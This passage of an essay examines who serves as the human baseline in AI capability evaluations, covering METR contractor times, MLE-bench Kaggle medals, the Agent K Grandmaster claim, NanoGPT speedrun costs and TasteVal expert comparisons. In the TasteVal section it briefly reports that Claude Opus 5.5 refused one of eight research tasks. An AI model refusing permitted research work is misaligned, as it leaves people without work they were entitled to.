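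The AI results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. On METR's main tasks, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, meaning it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take humans that long. Maintainers needed 20 minutes or less for five of the six jobs, so by their times o1 should have succeeded more often than not on each of those five, but it scored zero on three of them. Contractors took over an hour on all four jobs for which their times were measured, so by their times o1 should have failed more often than not, and its average score on those four was 0.43.

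However, similar times don't imply similar weaknesses. The models had knowledge of DVC and bootstrapping but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Contractor time may therefore become a worse guide to what AI can do as models get better at absorbing large codebases, even if it worked for these three.

Kwa and colleagues also compared the two groups as graders. Scores from different maintainers for the same work correlated at 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for contractors. Contractors also took longer to grade, averaging 8 minutes per solution against the maintainers' 3.5. An evaluation that reasonably uses outsiders to attempt the tasks may still need insiders to grade the results, particularly when no program can do the scoring.

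### How far the gap generalises

Only four jobs have both times. All four come from one repository at one organisation, and one of the contractors worked on a slightly different version of the job. A few more measurements could easily change the range.

A bigger problem is that all four jobs took the maintainers 20 minutes or less. The contractors needed 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers, and these differences vary much less than the ratios do. The data therefore fit a fixed amount of extra time, around 80 minutes to get oriented, at least as well as they fit a constant multiple. If the extra time were fixed, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor about nine hours and twenty minutes, only 1.17 times as long.

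A second check by Kwa and colleagues gave a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source software, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, but between two and three hours on two issues estimated at one to four hours. Recordings of 50 attempts at METR's main tasks also showed that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

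The time contractors spend learning a codebase may increase on longer jobs, since a large change usually requires knowing more of the code. The first part of Issue 9, which took a maintainer almost four hours, would have been the most informative comparison in the experiment, but there is no contractor time for it.

METR designed its main tasks to need little background, so the gap is probably smaller on those tasks than on its internal code. The full factor of 5 to 18 is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much to adjust a published time horizon than to an accurate correction.

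### What the gap is worth in months

A factor of five or eighteen sounds enormous, but time horizons have been growing exponentially, and exponential growth covers such factors fairly quickly. Suppose contractors take g times as long as maintainers on every task. A horizon in maintainer time is then the contractor horizon divided by g. For the maintainer horizon to reach any given length, the contractor horizon has to grow to g times that length, which takes log₂ g further doublings. If D is the doubling time,

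$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 g$$

A 5-fold gap takes 2.32 doublings to close, and an 18-fold gap takes 4.17. With the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the delay is 481 to 863 days, or roughly 16 to 28 months. The forecast date for AI handling month-long jobs would need to be that much later if "month-long" meant a month for someone who already knows the project.

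The doubling time has since shortened. METR (2026) revised its horizons in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Doubling time | Delay if the gap is 5× | Delay if the gap is 18× |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019–2025, original study) | 16 months | 28 months |
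| 131 days (models since 2023, revised) | 10 months | 18 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024, revised) | 7 months | 12 months |

The choice between contractors and maintainers now matters less for a forecast, because AI time horizons are growing faster and the same gap between the two groups means a shorter delay. If the gap on eight-hour tasks is really 1.17 times and horizons double every 131 days, the delay is about one month. The choice matters just as much as before for a statement about a single model, whose horizon still differs by the full factor depending on which group sets the baseline.

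Differences among METR's contractors also add uncertainty to its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and the measured doubling time would be too long.

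The formula assumes that the gap is the same for long and short tasks, but the SWE-bench check casts doubt on this. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from the SWE-bench estimates, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that this may be because the estimates were much too short for contractors on the easy issues and about right on the harder ones. Changing the reference group can therefore change the slope of the trend as well as shift it.

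The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Dividing o3's 110-minute horizon by 18 gives about 6 minutes, well inside the 2-to-30-minute range, so the formula overstates the delay in such cases. The problem is smaller for current models, whose horizons are many hours long.

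Long time horizons have a different weakness, because contractors have done very little of the work behind them. METR's revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. So for the strongest models, "human expert time" is increasingly a researcher's estimate of how long a contractor would take.

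### A capable outsider

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor", not for someone who already knows the project. It adds that its contractors' times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Kwa and colleagues also note that their baseliners are likely much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the times. A strong engineer who is new to the code could be faster or slower than an average one who knows it well, depending on the job.

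Contractors are a good baseline for the claim that an AI could replace a freelancer on a self-contained job, or a new employee in the first few days. They are a poor substitute for the staff of a frontier laboratory, who know their own code and build on last month's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Familiarity with the code can't easily explain the whole difference, since the largest gap in METR's own experiment was under 19 times, and real research is also much messier than METR's tasks. But a reader who took the contractor-based horizon as a description of work inside those companies would have been badly wrong.

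Contractors' times, like students' scores, make a model look more capable than it would in a comparison with a company's own engineers. That is an error on the side of caution in a safety decision, but it exaggerates the model's ability if the company wants to advertise it as equal to those engineers.

An evaluator who can only hire contractors can still find out how much their unfamiliarity with the code matters. One option is to give them paid time to learn the code before timing starts, as the SWE-bench estimates assume. Another is to have two or three insiders do a few of the same tasks and publish the ratio of contractors' times to insiders' times. At least one of those tasks should take an insider most of a day. METR's experiment has no comparison at that length, where the ratio would be very different if unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time than if it multiplies the time by a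 constant.

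## Competition entrants and public record holders

Evaluators can use competition entrants' public scores for free, whereas they have to pay contract engineers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) used these scores as the human baseline for 75 tasks, without recruiting any baseliners.

### From leaderboard to baseline

OpenAI researchers began with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They discarded the community contests, which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. Engineers then screened those by hand for relevance to modern ML work and reproducible grading. The final 75 include competitions to predict how quickly mRNA vaccine molecules degrade and to find ink in ancient scrolls.

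In a Kaggle contest, entrants upload predictions for test data whose answers they can't see. A public leaderboard shows their scores on part of that data while the contest runs, and a private leaderboard ranks them on the rest at the end. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard because some entrants tune their submissions to the public one. An agent gets the task, the data, and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. A program scores the agent's predictions and awards the medal that score would have earned on the private leaderboard. The main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn bronze or better.

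The agent doesn't take quite the same test as the entrants did. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so for many contests the researchers held back part of the public training data, usually a tenth, as a new test set. Human entrants often had weeks or months, and in many contests they could see their score on up to five submissions a day, whereas the agent learns only whether its file is valid. But the agent can use techniques invented after the contest closed, and it may have seen the winning solutions in training. Chan and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the task descriptions so that GPT-4o would be less likely to recognise the contests. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This result is reassuring about GPT-4o but doesn't show whether later models benefit from having seen the solutions.

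### One medal, different people

Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how many teams take part. MLE-bench applies them to all 75 contests, including those that gave no medals. Under these rules, the number of places that earn a medal is as follows:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| 250 | 100 (40%) | 50 (20%) | 10 (4%) |
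| 500 | 100 (20%) | 50 (10%) | 11 (2.2%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 200 (5%) | 18 (0.45%) |

An agent that beats 70% of teams would place about 75th in a contest with 250 teams and win bronze, but in a contest with 1,000 teams it would place about 300th and win no medal.

Chan and colleagues say the thresholds vary so that a medal reflects a similar achievement in every contest. In contests with 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 win medals. This is fair if the extra teams in a larger contest are all too weak to reach the top 100. But if large and small contests attract teams with the same mix of skill, bronze is four times as selective with 1,000 teams as with 250. A medal rate averaged over 75 contests doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

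Researchers also report how often an agent scores above the median entrant. *MLEvolve* (2026) adds a "beat ratio", the average percentage of human competitors that the agent outscores. Both measures are very sensitive to how many entrants barely try. Suppose 400 teams work hard on a contest and an agent's score would put it 200th. If another 600 teams upload one quick attempt each and all do worse, the agent is still 200th but now beats 80% of the field instead of about half. It wins no medal in either case, so the medal is the steadier measure here. With 4,000 casual teams instead of 600, however, the top 5% covers 220 places and the agent wins silver, even though its rank among the teams that worked hard is the same.

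A percentile describes an agent's performance better than a medal does when many teams tie for first. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 150 teams had a perfect score. An agent scoring 0.99996 wins no medal there, although it is at the 87.7th percentile. Those figures imply a field of about 1,220 teams, so medals stop at around 122nd place and perfect scores fill every medal position.

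### Who enters a Kaggle contest

ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and air-conditioning engineers, held a Kaggle contest in late 2019 to predict the hourly energy use of 1,448 buildings. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020) describes the 4,370 people who took part, in 3,614 teams. Kaggle sorts its users into five tiers: Novice, Contributor, Expert, Master and Grandmaster. More than half of the entrants (2,413) were Novices, nearly all of whom had entered at most one earlier contest, and 29 were Grandmasters.

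About 90% of the Novices and Contributors won no medal, while about a third of the Grandmasters did. Grandmasters were more successful, but there were so few that they won very few of the medals. If about 10% of the Novices won a medal, that is about 240 people, compared with about ten Grandmasters. An agent that reached bronze in this contest would have matched far more Novices than Grandmasters.

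The tiers are also a weaker measure of skill than their names suggest. They are based on what someone has done on Kaggle, so a professional data scientist who signs up for a first contest is a Novice. About two thirds of the Grandmasters finished outside the top 10%, which probably reflects the time they spent on the contest more than their ability.

Effort was low overall. The rules allowed each team two submissions a day for about nine weeks, or roughly 130, but the average team made 11. Entrants also shared 415 notebooks (documents with code that others can run), some of which contained complete solutions, so some teams may have been running other people's code.

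The scores near the top were very close. The winning team's error was 1.231, and the team in 367th place, just outside the medals, had an error of 1.28. The error around the middle of the leaderboard was about 1.35, so a team there could have reached the edge of the medals by cutting its error by about 5%. In a contest like this, a small improvement in the agent can move it past more than a thousand teams.

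"Above median" on a Kaggle leaderboard means better than a typical person who signed up and uploaded something. This group includes serious competitors, students following a tutorial, and people who lost interest after a weekend. Evaluators rarely want to make claims about that population. Kaggle publishes data on its users and their submissions, so an evaluator can make a better comparison by including only, for example, teams that made at least 20 submissions or had a member in the top two tiers.

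Chan and colleagues defend the medal rate as a demanding measure by noting that, as of October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. This is a useful reminder of how hard it is to do well in many competitions. But an agent has to attempt the 75 it is given, while those nine people chose which contests to enter over several years, and the count leaves out the ones in which they won nothing.

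The human baseline in MLE-bench is also a *composite expert*, an imaginary person who combines different specialists' results on different tasks. Different teams set the bronze thresholds in a medical imaging contest and a text contest. An agent with a 50% medal rate could have a wider range than any single entrant and still lose to the specialists in every contest.

### The "Grandmaster" claim for Agent K

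A month after MLE-bench appeared, a team from Huawei and two universities announced an agent at the top Kaggle tier. Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, ran their Agent K on 65 contests. It earned the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. Kaggle's Grandmaster title for competitions requires five golds. These are the contests behind the six:

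| Contest | Teams | Places that count as gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis on movie reviews | 860 | 11 |
| Playground series, season 3, episode 9 | 765 | 11 |
| Playground series, season 3, episode 15 | 693 | 11 |
| World Championship 2023, embryo classification | 111 | 10 |
| Sign-language image classification | 41 | 4 |
| "SBU AI final project" | 37 | 3 |

All six appear to be either playground contests, which Kaggle runs for practice, or community contests, which users set up. Kaggle awards no medals in either kind, so someone with only these six results would have no official gold medals and no Grandmaster title. The last contest on the list seems to be a university course project, and third place in it counts as much towards the total as eleventh place out of 860 in another.

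Grosnit and colleagues explain in a footnote that they added the word "level" because they counted community, playground and featured contests alike. They gave their human rivals medals under the same rule, which makes the comparison consistent but doesn't make the medals equivalent to those the title requires. Chan and colleagues had been more careful with a similar result. When OpenAI's o1-preview averaged seven golds on MLE-bench, they mentioned the five-gold requirement but immediately added that some of the contests gave no medals, that they had changed the data and grading, and that the agent often had newer technology than the entrants.

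Failures also don't reduce a medal total. The 65 contests include only those where Agent K set up the task and produced a submission, and an agent that enters more contests has more chances to reach five golds.

Grosnit and colleagues computed a rating for Agent K and 5,856 Kaggle users who had entered at least three of the same contests. As in chess, a player's rating rises when they finish ahead of strong opponents. Agent K was rated higher than about 63% of the group, which the researchers call comparable to an Expert, two tiers below Grandmaster.

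Yet Agent K's rating was within the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings. This is probably because most of the contests offered no medals, and a Grandmaster who spends one evening on a practice contest is rated on that evening's work. If so, Agent K matched Grandmasters who weren't working at the level that earned them the title.

The researchers later revised the paper, and its new title claims human-level performance but doesn't mention Grandmasters. The newer Agent K entered 81 contests and earned the equivalent of nine golds, but only four came from contests that award real medals, one fewer than Grandmaster status requires. The researchers also tested how much the agent benefited from using models released after a contest had closed. Without those submissions, it kept 19 of its 29 medals.

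### Current medal rates and live contests

In 2024, the best agent on MLE-bench, o1-preview, had a medal rate of 16.9% and scored above the median in 29.4% of attempts. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported a medal rate of 70.7% in November 2026 under the standard 24-hour limit. With 48 hours, the rate was 76.0%, or 57 medals in 75 contests.

Higher reported figures may not cover the whole benchmark. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) report 85.71% in *EurekAgent*, based on six medals in seven selected contests with one run on each. One more failure would have reduced the figure to 71%.

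We can't tell from past contests how much of the improvement comes from hindsight or memorised solutions. A contest that is still running avoids most of this problem, because nobody has published the winning solution yet and the human entrants have access to the same technology. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) submitted their agent's predictions to eight such contests on Kaggle, like any other team. On average it placed ahead of 92.6% of entrants. Its best position was 4th out of 1,966 teams, and its worst relative to field size was 22nd out of 167.

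By the medal thresholds above, all eight positions would count as medals: two golds, five silvers and a bronze. On the 75 past contests in MLE-bench, the same agent had a medal rate of 36%. It could read other entrants' public code in both settings, so that doesn't explain the difference. The choice of contests probably explains much of it. Four of the eight had fewer than 500 teams, which makes medals easier to win, and one was a playground contest. The contests were also still running, so other teams had time to improve. The 92.6% result shows that an agent can do well against current entrants, but with only eight contests, it is weak evidence about how far ahead the agent would be in general.

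Current leaderboards have a different problem because their entrants use AI too. NVIDIA describes how an employee directed language-model agents in a March 2026 playground contest to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. The first-place solution combined 150 models selected from 850. Comparing an agent with that leaderboard therefore partly means comparing it with other agents.

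Evaluators who want to use Kaggle entrants as a baseline have to choose between old and new contests, and both are imperfect. Leaderboards from before about 2023 mostly show what people could do without AI agents, but the solutions have been public for years. New contests have unseen problems, but it is unknown how much help entrants had from AI. OpenAI's MLE-Bench Revised avoids the choice by leaving human entrants out of the comparison.

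### The people behind the NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model faster, which is also the aim of OpenAI's NanoGPT test. Contestants use eight GPUs of a specified type, and each new record builds on the code of the last. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Ten of them produced 90% of the speed-up.

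These contributors specialize in exactly the task at hand, which is rarely true of Kaggle entrants. But the current record combines two years of successive improvements by several dozen people. An agent that starts from the original script and falls short of the record may still have done better than any of them would have done alone.

The records show what people achieved but not how long it took. METR wanted to know, so that it could compare what a given budget buys in human labour and in AI agents. In July 2026 it published interviews with two prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They estimated their hours for six of those:

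| Record | Training time removed | Hours | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The total is 142 hours for 9.8%, or 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model read the code changes for all the records and estimate the work involved. That gave 10 hours per 1%, but for the six records, the contributors' own estimates were 1.58 times the model's. METR corrected for this to get about 16 hours per 1%, which it prices at roughly $2,500.

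Two people are weak evidence for this number, and these two are unusual. They set 30% of the records but produced only 12% of the total speed-up, so most of the progress came from people METR didn't interview. The other 36 contributors set 57 records, an average of fewer than two each if each record is credited to one person, which means many of them were setting their first or second record. One interviewee spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about ten minutes on the most recent one.

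The estimate for everyone else also depends on the interviews, because the correction factor comes from the same six records. The language model's estimates for individual records were also poor. It estimated around 7 hours for record 46, while the contributor remembered spending 40, much of it reading research papers.

Most of the known omissions make the 16-hour estimate too low. It excludes the hours of people who tried and failed to set a record, because they don't appear on the list. METR also left out about 500 hours that one interviewee reported spending over the year on thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this is about 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the table. METR says the 16-hour figure is very uncertain and probably an underestimate.

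The uncertainty about human costs also affects the estimates for agents. METR had several agents work on the speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR then calculated the budget up to which an agent achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. For Opus 4.8, that budget is $3,300 if people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, $120 if they need $1,000, and $14,400 if they need $10,000. The two strongest models ranked in roughly the same order in all three cases, though they nearly tied in the $1,000 case. So the two interviews may be enough for a rough ranking of agents, but they can't support a claim about how much human work an agent replaces.

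Interviewing a third prolific contributor would add little to the estimate. Interviewing five or six people who each set a single record would be more useful, because it would show how long the work takes someone without a year of practice. The organisers could also ask contributors to log their hours as they work, including time spent on failed ideas, and report them with each submission.

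## Researchers from frontier AI laboratories

Safety thresholds for automated AI research mostly concern the staff of frontier laboratories, whereas NanoGPT record holders work on one small public script. Forecasts of AI improving itself also depend on how much of the laboratory researchers' work a model can take over. Few published tests compare models with these researchers. METR observed in July 2026 that most of the better benchmarks for optimising training algorithms report no human baseline, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours, and that the benchmark problems often don't resemble frontier research.

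### Cost, secrecy and conflicts of interest

The two studies below that hired researchers to design methods or experiments paid them $119 and $150 an hour. Evaluators can afford those rates for a short test, but a serious research problem can take more than a week. Someone with a demanding job at a frontier laboratory probably won't give up that many evenings at those rates.

Confidentiality limits what these researchers can contribute. A researcher may know an unpublished technique that would solve most of the task in an afternoon, but be unable to use it because it belongs to their employer. Their score would then understate what they could do at work.

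A laboratory that tests its model against its own staff avoids both problems, but it has a stake in the result. It chooses the employees, the tasks and the time limit, so it can make the human baseline stronger or weaker to suit its claim.

The employees have interests too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company investigated whether AI assistance explained why its models had begun to improve faster. It interviewed the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. They were best placed to know, but they were also judging how much credit they deserved relative to a tool. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

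### TasteVal's 24 experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reduced these problems in *TasteVal* by recruiting people with recent experience at major laboratories for a test that no AI developer runs. TasteVal, published in October 2026, has eight unpublished tasks that measure *experimental research taste*, meaning how well someone chooses experiments and interprets their results. A sample task, excluded from the benchmark, is to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) that will best train a small language model, out of about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages.

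Human and AI participants describe each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Each participant has 40 hours of computing on one GPU and 120 hours overall. Because the test requires no coding, a senior researcher who mostly directs other people's experiments could do well here, but might do badly on a test that required writing a fast kernel.

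All 24 baseliners had research experience directly related to their task. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. The list includes a chip company and a university, so the group is not a sample of frontier-laboratory staff, but it is closer to that population than the students and contractors in earlier baselines.

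Before the test, Jaffe and Sherburn gave each baseliner only a rough summary of the problem and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. The reading should reduce the kind of start-up time that slowed METR's contractors. The baseliners couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The median baseliner worked for 67 hours. The average run cost $9,123, including wages, computing and the coding agent's fees, or about $219,000 for all 24 runs. A run by Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, cost $282.

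### The compute multiplier

The main result is a *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing the model and the best human need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely finish level, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of whichever did worse. They count the full 40 hours for the weaker run, and for the stronger run only the hours it took to reach that score:

$$
m = \begin{cases} 40 \,/\, t_{\text{model}}(s_{\text{human}}) & \text{if the model finishes ahead} \\ t_{\text{human}}(s_{\text{model}}) \,/\, 40 & \text{if the human finishes ahead} \end{cases}
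$$

Here $s$ is a final score and $t(s)$ is the number of GPU hours a participant needs to reach it. If a model needs 20 hours to match the human's final score, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the best humans needed about 7% of its budget, just under three hours, to match its final score.

Each model made six attempts at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean of the multipliers within each task and then across tasks. They also reported a simpler measure, the final score on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best human's result.

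| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose interval lies entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven barely changes its multiplier. Opus 5.5 matched the best humans with less than half the compute, but its final results were only 14% better.

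The multiplier can also be unstable when two runs finish with close scores. Suppose the best human reaches a score of 1.00 at hour 20 and then stops improving. A model that also reaches 1.00 at hour 20 and finishes at 1.01 has a multiplier of 2. If the model had stalled at 0.99, a score the human also reached at around hour 20, its multiplier would be 0.5. A 2% difference in the final score changes the multiplier fourfold. Averaging over many runs reduces this instability somewhat, but a slightly better or worse human could still change the multiplier substantially on a close task.

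### Uncertainty about the humans

Jaffe and Sherburn report large variance in human performance, but their interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the multiplier doesn't include uncertainty about which people they recruited. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, redrawing the tasks and the models' runs at random 1,000 times and recomputing the multiplier each time, while keeping the human reference curve the same.

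In an invented example, three experts attempt a task, and the model passes their final scores after 4, 16 and 32 hours. Its multiplier against the best expert is 40/32, or 1.25. If that expert had declined the invitation, the multiplier would have been 40/16, or 2.5. A doubling on one of eight tasks would raise the overall multiplier by about 9%, and a doubling on all eight would double it. Conversely, if stronger recruits had set scores that took Opus 5.5 twice as long to reach on every task, its overall multiplier would have fallen from 2.30 to 1.15.

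Resampling the experts as well would only partly fix this. With two or three experts on a task, a resample can leave out the best one but can't add anyone better, so it could only weaken the human baseline. Publishing the model's result against each expert, or at least against the second best, would be more informative.

The human reference may also be slightly stronger than any one person. For each score, Jaffe and Sherburn take the fewest GPU hours that any of the task's experts needed to reach it, so the curve can combine one person's quick start with another's better finish.

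As with time horizons, the choice of baseliners affects the trend less than the level. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. They found that multipliers had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, so if the human baseline is wrong by a factor of two, the date when models overtake the experts shifts by only about three months.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions per human run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the human rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Rejections per proposed experiment were 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. The rejections used no GPU time, so they probably didn't hurt the scores much, but they did take the experts' time. A practice task would have been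 an easy precaution.

In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Experience at a frontier laboratory probably helped less on these tasks than it would in some other research. Each task runs on a single GPU and can be scored quickly and reliably, whereas that experience may be most valuable when an experiment is too expensive to repeat or nobody has agreed what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their scores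 might have fallen too.

### Safety researchers from outside the laboratories

Two studies from August 2026, both by researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, compared models with "experienced" AI safety researchers. Neither study chose its baseliners because they worked at a frontier laboratory.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce problems such as deception and susceptibility to manipulation in small language models. For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people through Surge AI, a company that supplies vetted experts. Each person had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems in the study. Participants earned $150 an hour, chose the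 problem they felt most confident about, and had up to eight hours per idea. A second expert reviewed each submission.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the humans chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the humans had to submit their ideas untested. This was a severe handicap because a method scored zero unless it improved every one of a problem's three to five benchmarks without damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero, and several of these researchers might have learned what to fix from a single trial run.

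The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they say researchers at frontier laboratories might have more incentive, resources and time to develop stronger ideas. The experiment shows that an agent with feedback soon overtakes an experienced person without it. To compare research ability, the evaluators would have to let the humans run experiments too, or judge the agents on their first, untested proposals.

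*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

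The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

To estimate the human figure, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the first researcher. Often no one else had rated both proposals in a pair, so they compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. When they used only pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified.

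Two of the ten researchers set about 70% of the answers. One researcher's preferences decided 38 of the 92 pairs, and another's decided 27. Four researchers set none. A model that scores 60% has therefore mainly failed to predict the preferences of two people, who may not be typical of the field.

The 77% is also a measure of agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. It applies only to pairs that one researcher found easy to separate. On proposals written for the same prompt, without filtering or discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. More experienced raters might agree more often, or they might have firmer opinions that conflict just as much. Having a few researchers from frontier laboratories score the same pairs would help show which.

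### Attempting the work and giving an opinion

The researchers in TASTE judged proposals, the same task the models did. In a staff survey, employees predict whether a model could do a job, but nobody attempts the job.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and manage long tasks. METR's later summary said that four of 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of scaffolding work, but left out the 50% probability.

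Even if the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, four out of 18 would be consistent with about 9% to 45% of the whole group. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with the respondents this time, and it suspects that both counts would have fallen if it had, as they did with the previous model. The survey also asked about an entry-level employee, while the company's threshold at the time referred to its entire research staff.

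Anthropic had good reason to ask its staff, because its formal tests were no longer much use. Mythos Preview had passed the level that the company equates with eight hours of human work on every research task that had one, and the 40-hour level on two of three. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer therefore relied mainly on qualitative judgement to decide that the model hadn't reached the threshold, drawing on conversations with employees and on how they used the model. Employees can notice weaknesses that an eight-hour problem would not reveal. The respondents said the model struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks and to understand the organisation's priorities.

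Staff opinions can also be wrong in ways that attempting a task would expose. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

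In a separate survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic has made almost nothing public about how it conducted the survey, not even the question it asked. Anthropic estimates that the model speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because research also depends on computing power.

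A laboratory that can't spare its researchers for a full baseline can still base their estimates on actual work. In one external test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning result. Nobody had timed a person finding those insights, but the testers used people's attempts at a simplified version of the task to estimate that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement what the model had found. The same approach could improve a staff survey. Each respondent could name a job they finished in the past month and how long it took, then give the model the same job and grade the result.

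## Setting and testing the experience requirement

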